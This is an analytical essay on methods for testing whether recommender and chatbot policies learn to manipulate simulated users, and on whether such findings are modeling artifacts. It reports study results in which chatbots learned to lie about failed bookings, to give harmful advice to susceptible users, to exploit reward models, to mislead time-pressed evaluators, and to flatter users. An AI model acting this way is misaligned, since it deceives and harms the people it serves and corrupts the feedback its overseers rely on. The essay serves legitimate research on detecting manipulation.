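Varying one parameter at a time can miss manipulation when parameters interact. For a two-item user with malleability 0.01 and a policy with a discount factor of 0.9, always showing B earns less than always showing A. This remains true if only the malleability is raised to 0.1 or only the discount factor is raised to 0.99. If both are raised, B earns 25.9 more than A. A researcher who tried the two changes separately would miss this and report a robust absence of manipulation.

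Changing one parameter at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of parameters grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) shows this geometrically. If every parameter runs from −1 to 1, the possible combinations fill a cube, and changing one parameter at a time from the center never leaves the ball that just touches the cube's faces. With two parameters, the ball is a disc that covers 79 percent of the square. With ten, it fills 0.25 percent of the cube, so the analysis leaves 99.75 percent of the possible combinations unexplored (Saltelli, 2016).

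That figure somewhat understates the method's value, because if the parameters don't interact, the results in the unexplored corners can be predicted from the runs already done. The method is also good at showing how a simulation works. Ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg (2016) compared several methods on simulated agents who harvest a renewable resource, in *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?* No method gave a complete picture, and the researchers recommended starting with an extended version of one-at-a-time analysis.

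### Every combination

A factorial design runs every combination of the chosen values. For the two-item user, an example design combines five discount factors with three update rules: fast (malleability 0.1), slow (0.01), and fast with the pull that undoes 0.15 of the distance covered at each step. Each cell gives the total reward from always showing B minus the total from always showing A, in a session with no end.

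| Update rule | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −0.3 | −0.13 | 2.4 | 25.9 | 295.8 |
| Slow | −0.3 | −3.0 | −5.7 | −0.01 | 260.0 |
| Fast with pull to baseline | −0.3 | −3.0 | −6.0 | −30.0 | −300.0 |

Manipulation is advantageous in four of the 15 cells: three for the fast user, one for the slow user and none for the user with the pull.

Variance-based indices, also called Sobol indices, measure how much each parameter contributes to such differences. The first-order index of a parameter *X* for an outcome *Y* is

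*S* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*).

To compute the first-order index for *X*, researchers group the runs by their value of *X*, average the outcome within each group, and divide the variance of those averages by the variance over all runs. The variance that the first-order indices don't explain comes from interactions.

If a cell scores 1 when manipulation is worthwhile and 0 when it isn't, the averages are 0.6, 0.2 and 0 for the three rules, and 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 for the five discount factors. The rule and the discount factor each account for 32 percent of the variance on their own, and their interaction accounts for the other 36 percent. Interactions also matter in an eight-input example by Sobol′ (2001), where the interaction between the two dominant inputs accounts for 11 percent of the variance, about five times as much as any of the other six inputs does alone.

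These indices depend on the range of values the researcher chose. If the grid had only the two highest discount factors, the update rule would explain 67 percent of the variance and the discount factor 11 percent. Testing a parameter over a narrow range can therefore easily make it look unimportant.

### Why "4 of 15" is not a probability

The share of cells in the grid that show manipulation, 4 of 15, depends on which rows and columns went into the table, so it is not a 27 percent chance of manipulation. Replacing 0.9 with 0.91 and 0.99 with 0.991 raises the share to 6 of 15. Adding three more rules with a strong pull to the original grid lowers it to 4 of 30.

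To turn the count into a probability, a researcher would have to know how common each kind of user is and how often companies use each discount factor, and nobody has good estimates of either. Averaging over the discount factor is also odd, since the company picks it.

The boundary between the cells that pay and those that don't is more informative. For this user, manipulation pays when δ^*k* is above 0.5, where *k* is the number of showings needed to bring the user halfway to B. A pull to baseline raises *k*:

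| Distance covered that the pull undoes per step | Showings of B needed | Break-even discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.906 |
| 5 percent | 9 | 0.926 |
| 9 percent | 15 | 0.955 |
| 10 percent or more | Never enough | None |

Unlike the count, this table would still be useful after someone had measured the pull in real users, because they could look up the result for the value they measured. In *Multiversal Simulacra*, Michael Ekstrand recommends drawing such "response curves" for this reason. The researcher doesn't need to know where a real system lies on the curve, as long as later research might find out.

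The boundary also shows which verdicts are fragile, which a count of cells does not. The fast user at a discount factor of 0.9 and the slow user at 0.99 are very close to the boundary, while the user with the pull is far from it at every discount factor.

### Replacing whole formulas

The third row of the grid is a structural check. It changes the user model's formula, not just the value of a parameter, because no value of malleability makes a mere-exposure user stop 40 percent of the way to B. The four alternative cues that Williams and colleagues gave their therapy chatbot are also a structural check.

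Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments built on different formulas, including two from earlier papers. Recommenders that did well on recorded data also tended to earn high ratings from the simulated users across a range of environments. Recommending a larger part of the catalog went with higher ratings in some environments but not others. A study with only one environment couldn't have shown that the first result was more general than the second. But users' preferences could change in only one of the six environments, so the study is a poor guide to preference-update rules.

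A study can test many algorithms and datasets while relying on a single model of the user. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulated eight algorithms and two corrections for popularity bias on four datasets. In every simulation, users picked one of 30 recommended items with equal probability and rated it about 4, and their tastes never changed. The paper's conclusions may well hold across algorithms and datasets, but the experiment can't show whether they hold for users who choose more selectively or whose tastes change.

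*UserArena* (2026) tests eight simulators on two ranking policies that an online shop had already tried on real customers. All eight correctly predicted which policy got the higher click rate, but their estimates of the difference ranged from 0.4 percent to 215 percent of the real one. Agreement among simulators therefore supports a claim about the direction of an effect better than one about its size, although the lowest estimate was so close to zero that it barely counts as agreement.

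### Every defensible specification

Psychologists must make many choices when they turn raw data into a dataset, and different reasonable choices can produce different results. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) propose running the analysis on every reasonable version of the dataset and reporting all the results.

A multiverse analysis of manipulation would cover every defensible combination of update rule, choice model, discount factor, session length, mix of users and measure. It should vary the measure too because Winecoff and colleagues found that changing one line of the measure's code can reverse a conclusion.

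Deciding which combinations of assumptions are defensible is hard. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a multiverse by Ganslmeier and Vlandas with 3.6 billion combinations. Auspurg criticized it for exaggerating the uncertainty by including mostly inferior combinations. The same objection applies to the 15-cell grid. Each company should ignore the columns whose discount factors don't suit how it trains its recommender, such as 0 if it trains to keep subscribers for years or 0.999 if it trains on the next click.

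Simulations with language models add choices that are easy to overlook. *ODD+LLM* (2026) reports a multiverse analysis of one such simulation, with 20 runs per version. Dropping one instruction stated in the original paper, apparently that the model should act as an external observer, changed the outcome qualitatively. *ODD+LLM* acknowledges that the version without this instruction is not a defensible reconstruction, so the result is not evidence against the original finding. It does show how easily someone repeating the work could get a different answer.

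*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends rewording the prompts, paraphrasing the descriptions of users, changing the starting conditions and varying the randomness of the model's output. It also notes that researchers rarely run such checks.

### Users who cannot change

These methods show when a verdict changes, but not that the policy behaves as it does *because* it can influence users. To show that, the researcher needs to run a control with the update rule switched off, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation requires.

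A comparison that uses only static users as a control can't distinguish steering from keeping up with drifting tastes. It would help to add a third group of users whose preferences drift as they would under random recommendations, whatever the policy shows. If a policy behaves the same way with these users as with influenceable ones, it is probably following their tastes rather than steering them.

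Some simulators make the basic control easy. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, in *SARDINE* (2024), describe one with 13 adjustable parameters, among them session length, the number of items shown at once, the randomness of clicks, and three that govern boredom. Users who click on too much of one topic get bored and stop clicking for a while. The influence of recommendations depends on a single weight, ω. After each step, a user's new preferences are

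ω × old preferences + (1 − ω) × average of the clicked items.

Setting ω to 1 turns influence off, and the environments with influence use 0.95. Two of the nine ready-made environments differ only in ω, so comparing them isolates the effect of influence. The trained policies performed broadly similarly in both, but Deffayet and colleagues measured clicks and boredom, not whether any policy had steered its users.

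The simplest environment, with static users, is a worse control for the environment with both boredom and influence because the discount factor also differs (0 and 0.8, respectively). A recommender that always shows the best match gets 100 clicks out of 100 from static users and about 50 from users who get bored. The best trained policy gets about 70 from users who get bored. That gain shows that planning helps, but not whether the policy planned to avoid boredom or to change tastes.

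SARDINE's default settings probably give a recommender little to gain from changing users' tastes. If the recommender shows one item with match *x*, the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−100(*x* − 0.65))), so a match of 0.8 already makes a click practically certain and pulling the user closer adds nothing. If the 100 is lowered to 2, the noisiest setting that Deffayet and colleagues tested, improving the match from 0.8 to 1 raises the chance of a click from 57 to 67 percent. But at a discount factor of 0.8, rewards lose half their weight about every three steps, which is fast compared with users who move 5 percent of the way per step. To test for manipulation with SARDINE, a researcher would first have to change both the 100 and the discount factor.

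A thorough check would take a lot of computation. A full factorial design with two values for each of 13 parameters has 8,192 combinations. Deffayet and colleagues trained every policy five times for 500,000 steps, and doing the same for each combination would take 40,960 training runs per algorithm.

### Training on several user models

An ensemble of user models can serve as a test or as part of the training itself. There are three basic procedures:

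1. Train the policy on one user model, then test it on the others.
2. Train it on a mixture, so that each session draws a user model at random.
3. Train it to maximize its reward from whichever model gives it the least.

The three two-item users can illustrate all of them. The table gives total rewards at a discount factor of 0.99. The last policy shows B eight times, then keeps showing it only if B's reward has risen. Otherwise, it returns to A permanently.

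| Policy | Fast | Slow | Fast with pull | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always B | 75.9 | 49.99 | 20 | 48.6 | 20 |
| Try B, then decide | 75.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 57.1 | 47.7 |

Suppose training on the fast user produces a policy that always shows B. With the third user, this policy attempts the same manipulation and moves the user 40 percent of the way, but doing so earns it 20 instead of 50. Researchers should therefore record the policy's actions, the shift in the user and the reward separately, because "the manipulation didn't transfer" could refer to any of the three.

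If a policy manipulates only the user model it trained on, the finding depends on that model, but this doesn't show that real systems are safe. A platform that trains on real people will learn whatever works on them, which could include manipulation if people resemble the one user model on which it is rewarded. Failure to transfer to other user models is more reassuring when a company trains its policy entirely in simulation before release.

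The result of training on the mixture depends on whether the policy can react to each user's feedback. If it must choose one item for everybody and stick to it, A scores higher, 50 to 48.6. If it can react, the best policy in the table tries to change everyone and persists with those who respond. In that case, training on the mixture teaches the policy to look for users it can change, so varying the user models may not discourage manipulation.

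Worst-case training selects A, the policy that doesn't manipulate. It is a useful safeguard but a weak test, since a single user model in the ensemble on which manipulation doesn't increase reward is enough to produce this result. A policy that still manipulates after worst-case training is much stronger evidence, because manipulation must then increase reward, or at least not reduce it, on the user model that limits the policy's reward.

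No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used an ensemble of simulated users to test for manipulation. The nearest work asks whether chatbots and similar agents do their jobs well with unfamiliar users:

- *MIMESIS* (2026) tests agents with nine user models that played no part in training. Three training methods came out in the same order with all nine.
- *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) trained a customer-service agent on a mixture of simulated personalities. Its score rose from 0.675 to 0.750 with ordinary simulated users, and from 0.213 to 0.250 with skeptical, incoherent, impatient or confused ones.
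- *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned more reward in training but got worse at the actual task. Testing with a different language model in the user's role helped to expose this. An agent trained with a more varied user held up better.

The last result is the closest to manipulation, because the agent learned to exploit quirks of its simulated user. But those quirks came from the language model used to simulate the user, and nobody checked whether exploiting them harmed the user's interests.

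Not every simulated user in an ensemble has to be realistic. Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* that modeling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender. They instead design simple users to test extreme cases. For example, they consider it worth knowing whether a food recommender would encourage someone to skip meals for dessert, even if very few people are susceptible.

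### Errors that every model shares

The best evidence on the limits of ensembles comes from reward models, which chatbots learn to exploit by finding replies that the models overrate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. They used a much larger reward model in place of real people.

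The lowest-score and variance-penalty methods showed no sign of exploitation when used to pick the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 replies. With reinforcement learning, they reduced exploitation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for diverging from the original chatbot.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used preferences from real people and compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, the five members shared their pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) and differed only in the later fine-tuning. In the other, each member was pretrained separately. On a summarization task, summaries chosen with a single reward model beat the starting system's summaries 85.3 percent of the time. The first kind of ensemble raised this to 87.3 percent and the second to 90 percent.

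Even the more varied ensembles failed in five ways. For instance, about 8 percent of the replies in the human data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the chatbot's replies did. Summaries also doubled in length. Averaging didn't help because every member of the ensemble scored lists and long summaries highly.

Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve math problems from the judgments of several evaluators. The ensemble made training smoother, but accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed even though the answers were wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that improvements under a substitute reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough,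 and uses this to explain why averaging rewards across an ensemble helps. The explanation holds only if the average approaches the true reward as members are added, which it can't do if they all err in the same direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for the loss. If *J* members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble is worth only

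*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent members. Nine members with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

They also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the members' scores alone. If every member overrates a certain reply by 3 points, the scores look exactly as they would if the reply really were 3 points better and no member had overrated it. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between members, so finding shared errors requires outside information, such as measurements from real people.

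For simulated users, running one formula with several parameter values is the closest match to the less varied ensembles. Using different formulas is better, but they can still share an assumption. For example, all three two-item users give B a reward of 0.8 once they are past halfway. If real users gave it 0.5, manipulation would not be the better strategy in any of the 15 cells, and comparing the three rules would not reveal the mistake.

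Ensembles of language models have a similar weakness, because nine different chatbots playing users may all be unrealistic in the same way. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots told to play a user produce unrealistic conversations. One remedy it suggests is keeping simulated conversations short so that errors don't build up. In a test of manipulation, short conversations would also cut off the slow strategies the test is supposed to find.

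### Is agreement between models evidence?

Philosophers of biology have argued about this since 1966, when the ecologist Richard Levins published *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Because every model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, Levins proposed studying several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they share.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993, in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. If all the models imply a result and one of them is true, the result is true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence about the world, since it might come from something the models share. Orzack and Sober also doubted that anyone could say what makes two models independent.

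Levins answered that the strategy separates results that follow from the models' common core from results that follow from a particular simplification, and was never meant to replace observation. Michael Weisberg developed this idea in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). The researcher first looks for a result that many models share, then for the common structure that produces it, and finally states a conditional claim that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the structure is present. Comparing models supports this claim, but finding out whether a real system has the structure requires data.

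Weisberg's version fits simulated users best. The conditional from the two-item grid is roughly that if a policy can move users to a state where they give more reward, and the gain comes soon enough to outweigh the early loss, then the best policy changes the users. This conditional is close to a theorem, and more simulations would add little to it. Whether real users can reach such a state, and how quickly, is an empirical question.

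Ekstrand accepts something like Orzack and Sober's condition in his case for simulating many possible worlds. He argues that our observations fit many accounts of how users behave, so researchers should simulate a range of them, hoping that one matches the real world, and let later research narrow the range. Until then, he suggests that getting the assumptions exactly right matters less if a result is stable across plausible ones, and that a result is highly tentative if modest changes overturn it. By this rule, the finding that manipulation isn't worthwhile is tentative for the fast two-item user at a discount factor of 0.9, since it fails at 0.91. For the user with the strong pull, the finding holds at every discount factor below 1, provided the pull itself is real.

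## Whether the positive findings are artifacts of the models

A finding of manipulation is an artifact if it comes from a modeling choice that has no counterpart in real users. Critics can charge that researchers build simulations in which changing or exploiting users earns more reward, so policies trained to maximize reward only reproduce what the researchers assumed. Carroll and colleagues chose their setup so that a policy would act on its incentives, and they made users easier to serve when their preferences fell in one region. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule that makes readers click more on their own side's articles after seeing the other side's. Williams and colleagues told their rating model that some users want harmful advice.

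### What training had to find

The usual reply is that the researchers supplied an incentive but not the behavior, so the experiments test whether ordinary training produces the behavior without instruction. This reply is weaker when the behavior is easy to learn. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had only three actions, and its training method provably converges to the best policy. Once the payoffs favored a polarizing phase, the learned policy was almost certain to include one.

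The chatbots had to discover much more during training. Williams and colleagues started from a version of Llama whose safety training already made nearly all its replies harmless and often discouraged the replies that would earn the most reward. New behavior could arise only through random variation, so they didn't assume harmful behavior would emerge and were surprised when it did within a few rounds. Their earlier experiments used a different method, which only trained the model to imitate the highest-rated conversations. The results were similar, though they came more slowly and less reliably, so the finding doesn't depend on one algorithm.

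The booking setting provides the best evidence that the chatbot discovered tactics in training. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted that its booking tool had failed. The researchers set up this penalty for honesty, but the chatbot learned through training to lie about bookings, discourage them, or keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. In the therapy setting, the rating model's instructions already described what susceptible users wanted to hear, so the chatbot had less to discover.

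### One plausible case

Researchers can also reply that one plausible case is enough to show that manipulation *can* happen. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their environments are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that lead to better ratings later. They consider this acceptable for a claim of this kind, and they give four reasons why real feedback might reward harm: people like validation, they rate replies before the consequences appear, they can't see everything a chatbot does, and a few may deliberately reward bad behavior.

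This defense works well for the booking setting. Real tools sometimes fail, and the chatbot can see when they do. If the tool failed in 1 percent of conversations instead of all of them, lying would be rewarded just as much in those conversations, though the chatbot would have fewer examples to learn from.

The defense is weaker for the advice setting, where every simulated user who tries something harmful has a good experience. An evening of gambling may feel good, but many gamblers lose on their first night. Williams and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could learn which users are likely to enjoy the experience and encourage only them. But predicting who will enjoy a first night of gambling is much harder than targeting therapy users whose notes imply they are gullible.

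### The comparison with Schelling

Winecoff and colleagues defend unrealistic simulations more generally by comparing them to Schelling's segregation model. They argue that realism can hinder an experiment by making it harder to attribute an outcome to a single cause. By this standard, Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation benefits from having only three news sources and five types of reader.

However, real neighborhoods were already segregated when Schelling built his model, so it offered a possible cause for a known pattern. Nobody has shown that a deployed recommender puts its users through a polarizing phase, so Kasirzadeh and Evans's result is a prediction and still needs evidence that this phase occurs.

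Kasirzadeh and Evans's result is also much closer to their assumptions than Schelling's is to his. Schelling's residents care only about who lives next to them, yet the whole city separates. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that opposing articles make readers more profitable, and find that a profit-seeking recommender shows them opposing articles. The simulation does show that the later gain outweighs the early loss of clicks, which the assumption alone didn't guarantee. But the result can't be more convincing than the evidence that opposing articles affect real readers as assumed.

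### Do opposing views make people more partisan?

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their polarization rule as greatly simplified but rooted in sociological findings. They cite *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), a field experiment that began with 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. The researchers offered randomly chosen members of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and others on the opposing side. Before and after, participants answered ten policy questions that placed them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

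Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on average, a shift unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The estimate rises to 0.60 points for Republicans who correctly answered every question about the account's messages, but this isn't separate evidence of a stronger effect, because the method in effect attributes the whole group's shift to the 53 of 316 Republicans who met that standard. Dividing 0.12 by their share of the group gives about 0.7, close to the published figure.

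The experiment only partly supports the polarization rule. Under the rule, opposing articles harden the views of left-wing and right-wing readers equally, but Bail and colleagues found a clear effect on only one side. The simulated effect also looks far too large. In the simulation, seven opposing articles raise a strong-left reader's chance of clicking on a left-wing item from 0.40 to about 0.58. In the experiment, an offer to see about 700 opposing messages moved Republicans' survey answers by 0.12 of a point. The comparison is rough, because clicks are not survey answers and over 40 percent of Republicans declined the offer. But the two results would match only if a small shift in attitudes caused a very large change in clicks.

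Bail and colleagues also couldn't identify what caused the shift. Participants may have reacted to seeing more political content of any kind, or to hearing from political elites, rather than to the opposing views themselves.

Other researchers have rarely found this kind of backlash. Bail and colleagues note that two studies failed to replicate earlier reports that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports three large survey experiments, one on a nationally representative sample. They found no backlash, even under conditions where theory would most predict it. A later note, *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, lists eight corrections but leaves the main finding unchanged. In all three experiments, the effects ran in the direction of the information people received.

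People may resist only when an argument attacks something they care deeply about. *Confronting Core Issues* describes an experiment that used GPT-3, an early language model, to write arguments against each participant's position on the issue that mattered most to them. Participants became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

An ordinary opposing article seldom hardens anyone's views, so the charge that the findings are artifacts holds against the polarization rule as Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote it. A narrower rule, in which only hostile content hardens views, is still plausible. The backlash evidence doesn't apply to the simulated users of Carroll and colleagues or of Williams and colleagues, because those users don't react against opposing views.

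### Audits of real recommenders

Curmei and colleagues note that theoretical models of changing preferences tend to predict polarization and extremism, but audits of real recommenders have not found effects that strong. Either the models misrepresent people, or real recommenders behave differently from the simulated ones.

The audits themselves use simulated users. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) compares programs that copied real people's viewing with "counterfactual" programs that picked videos by a fixed rule. This separates the effect of the recommendations from what users were looking for anyway. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the study, says in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical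 content than they usually do.

Audits have produced conflicting results. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which researchers used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content. But the videos became only slightly more extreme as an account followed successive recommendations.

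An audit program has no opinions that could shift, so in simulation terms it is a user without a preference-update rule. Audits can show what a recommender offers to people with a certain history, but not whether it changes them or whether the company would gain if it did. They are good evidence against the claim that YouTube was pushing most viewers towards extreme videos at the time of the audits, but weak evidence about whether a policy could do better by changing its users.

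### Experiments with real viewers

Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that resembled YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations matched the political slant of the previous video in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. The fourth experiment gave people fixed sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

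The slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. But attitudes hardly moved. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the only clear shifts in the first three experiments were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment.

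These results are strong evidence against the idea that slanted recommendations quickly radicalize most viewers. They are less informative about how malleable people are, because people watched such similar videos under the two versions. Each participant chose four videos, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is only a quarter to half of one video. Moderates' attitudes did respond to whether their first video was liberal or conservative, so at least some participants could be influenced.

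A longer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, found larger political effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Some participants had to switch feeds, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

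| Outcome | Effect of turning the algorithm on | Effect of turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

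Earlier research on Facebook and Instagram only turned the algorithm off and found no political effect. The results from X show why that design can mislead researchers. If the algorithm's effect on people lasts after it is turned off, researchers may see no change and wrongly conclude that the algorithm never had an effect.

Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the lasting effect to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was turned off. This supports the assumption in many simulations that a recommender's influence can outlast its recommendations. But the simulated users described so far don't have a list of followed accounts, which is part of what lasted here.

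The experiment doesn't show a manipulation incentive. The algorithm made people use X more and made their views more conservative, but nothing indicates that the change in views caused the extra use. The effects of turning the algorithm on were also estimated from the 24 percent of participants who had been using the chronological feed, and those users may differ from everyone else.

### Why small averages don't settle it

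Liu and colleagues could reliably detect average effects no smaller than about 0.02 to 0.04 on their policy scale. Suppose slanted recommendations moved 2 percent of viewers by 0.5, half the scale, and had no effect on anyone else. The average shift would be 0.01, too small to detect reliably. The affected group would have to make up 4 to 8 percent of viewers for the average shift to be detectable. But YouTube had more than 2.1 billion monthly users, and 2 percent of them is more than 42 million people.

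Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups. There is some evidence of uneven effects on X, where Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the effect on views about the investigations into Trump was concentrated among his more loyal supporters.

Still, the possibility of a hidden minority is not evidence that one exists, and a study could look for one by measuring how much individual changes vary. In the example above, slanted recommendations change a few people's attitudes by half the scale and don't affect the rest, so individual changes would vary more than under balanced recommendations. If the changes between surveys otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.1, the minority would raise it to about 0.12, which a study with several hundred people in each group could probably detect.

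Short experiments also can't distinguish a slow, steady change from one that soon stops. Suppose each video moves a viewer 0.1 percent of the remaining distance towards some position. After five videos, the viewer has moved 0.5 percent of the way, too little for any survey to detect. After 1,000 videos, or 100 days at ten a day, the viewer has moved 63 percent.

Suppose a second viewer is also pulled back towards their original position, losing 1 percent of the distance covered so far at each step. After five videos, this viewer has moved 0.49 percent of the way, almost the same as the first, but will never get further than 9 percent. The two viewers are indistinguishable in a 23-minute session, the average length in Liu and colleagues' experiments, even though a policy that optimizes for the long term might gain a lot from changing the first viewer and nothing from changing the second.

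The seven weeks on X changed opinions on current events, but not party loyalty or hostility between the parties. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may need longer to shift. That would fit a simulation in which parts of a user's state change at different speeds. An equally good explanation is that party loyalty barely responds to a feed.

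### Negative findings can be artifacts too

A simulation can also miss an incentive that would exist with real users, possibly because it limits too tightly how far preferences can move. Critics raise the opposite objection to models in which preferences grow without bound. Kasirzadeh and Evans cap click probabilities at 0.75. If a left-wing reader already clicks on 73 percent of left-wing items and 22 steps remain in the session, showing one right-wing article loses 0.63 of a click. Because of the cap, it adds only 0.02 to each of the 21 later steps, or 0.42 in total. With only the cap removed, the average polarization factor of 1.055 would add 0.04 per step, or 0.84 in total, and polarizing this reader would increase total clicks.

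Giving the policy too few actions can also hide an incentive. Suppose one in ten right-wing articles is vitriolic and multiplies left-wing readers' chance of clicking on left-wing items by 1.10, while the rest are civil and have no effect. If the recommender can choose only "a right-wing article", its choice multiplies that chance by 1.01 on average. This is well below the 1.036 needed to make polarizing the strong-left reader worthwhile, so the simulation would find no manipulation.

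If the recommender can pick out the vitriolic articles, showing seven of them and then only left-wing items gets about 12 clicks in the remaining 22 steps, compared with 8.8 from left-wing items alone. This assumes that the reader clicks on vitriolic articles as rarely as on other right-wing ones. The rare backlash that psychologists have found could be enough to create an incentive if the policy can find the content that triggers it. Real platforms have millions of items, so having only a few categories is a serious weakness in a simulation.

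Weak training is another possible cause, as in Williams and colleagues' unstable runs over longer conversations. Experiments on real people have a related limitation. Liu and colleagues set the slant of their recommendations by hand instead of training an algorithm to learn which videos would change viewers' attitudes the most. Their results show the effect of a crude slant in a short session. A policy trained on viewers' reactions could have a larger effect, or it might offer no improvement.

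### What people reward

The chatbot simulations depend on a different assumption, that people sometimes reward replies that mislead or harm them. Williams and colleagues cite direct evidence for this from a study with human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024). After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), models became better at convincing evaluators but not at giving correct answers. Evaluators working under time limits became more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

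This supports the booking experiment's assumptions that people approve of bad work when they can't easily check it, and that standard training teaches models to exploit this without anyone intending it. It doesn't support the assumption that a chatbot will target particular people, because the models had no information about who would judge them.

Williams and colleagues argue that evaluators should therefore be harder to exploit than users, which would make the study's estimates conservative. That seems right for flattery and personal advice. It is less clear for programming, because a user who runs faulty code will often discover that it doesn't work, while an evaluator with only a few minutes may not.

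OpenAI's experience in April 2025 provides evidence from a deployed product. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update within days. The chatbot praised bad ideas, validated users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the release, a trial with a small share of users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

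The episode supports the assumption that real users' ratings can favor agreeable replies over good ones, and makes it more believable that a company would release the version users rate most highly, as Williams and colleagues assumed. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The model also flattered users in general rather than a susceptible few, as one would expect of a mild tactic.

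*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested people's reactions to flattery more directly. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering advice about personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated this advice as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The simulations likewise assume that the same replies can change people's attitudes and earn their approval. The experiments did not test whether the change in attitude raised the ratings, and people may have rated the advice highly simply because they enjoyed hearing that they were right.

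*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, looks for the same pattern in 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. This is the closest evidence so far for the feedback that Williams and colleagues simulated, but it comes only from users who chose to leave a rating. The higher average rating could reflect either a few very susceptible users or a mild preference shared by many.
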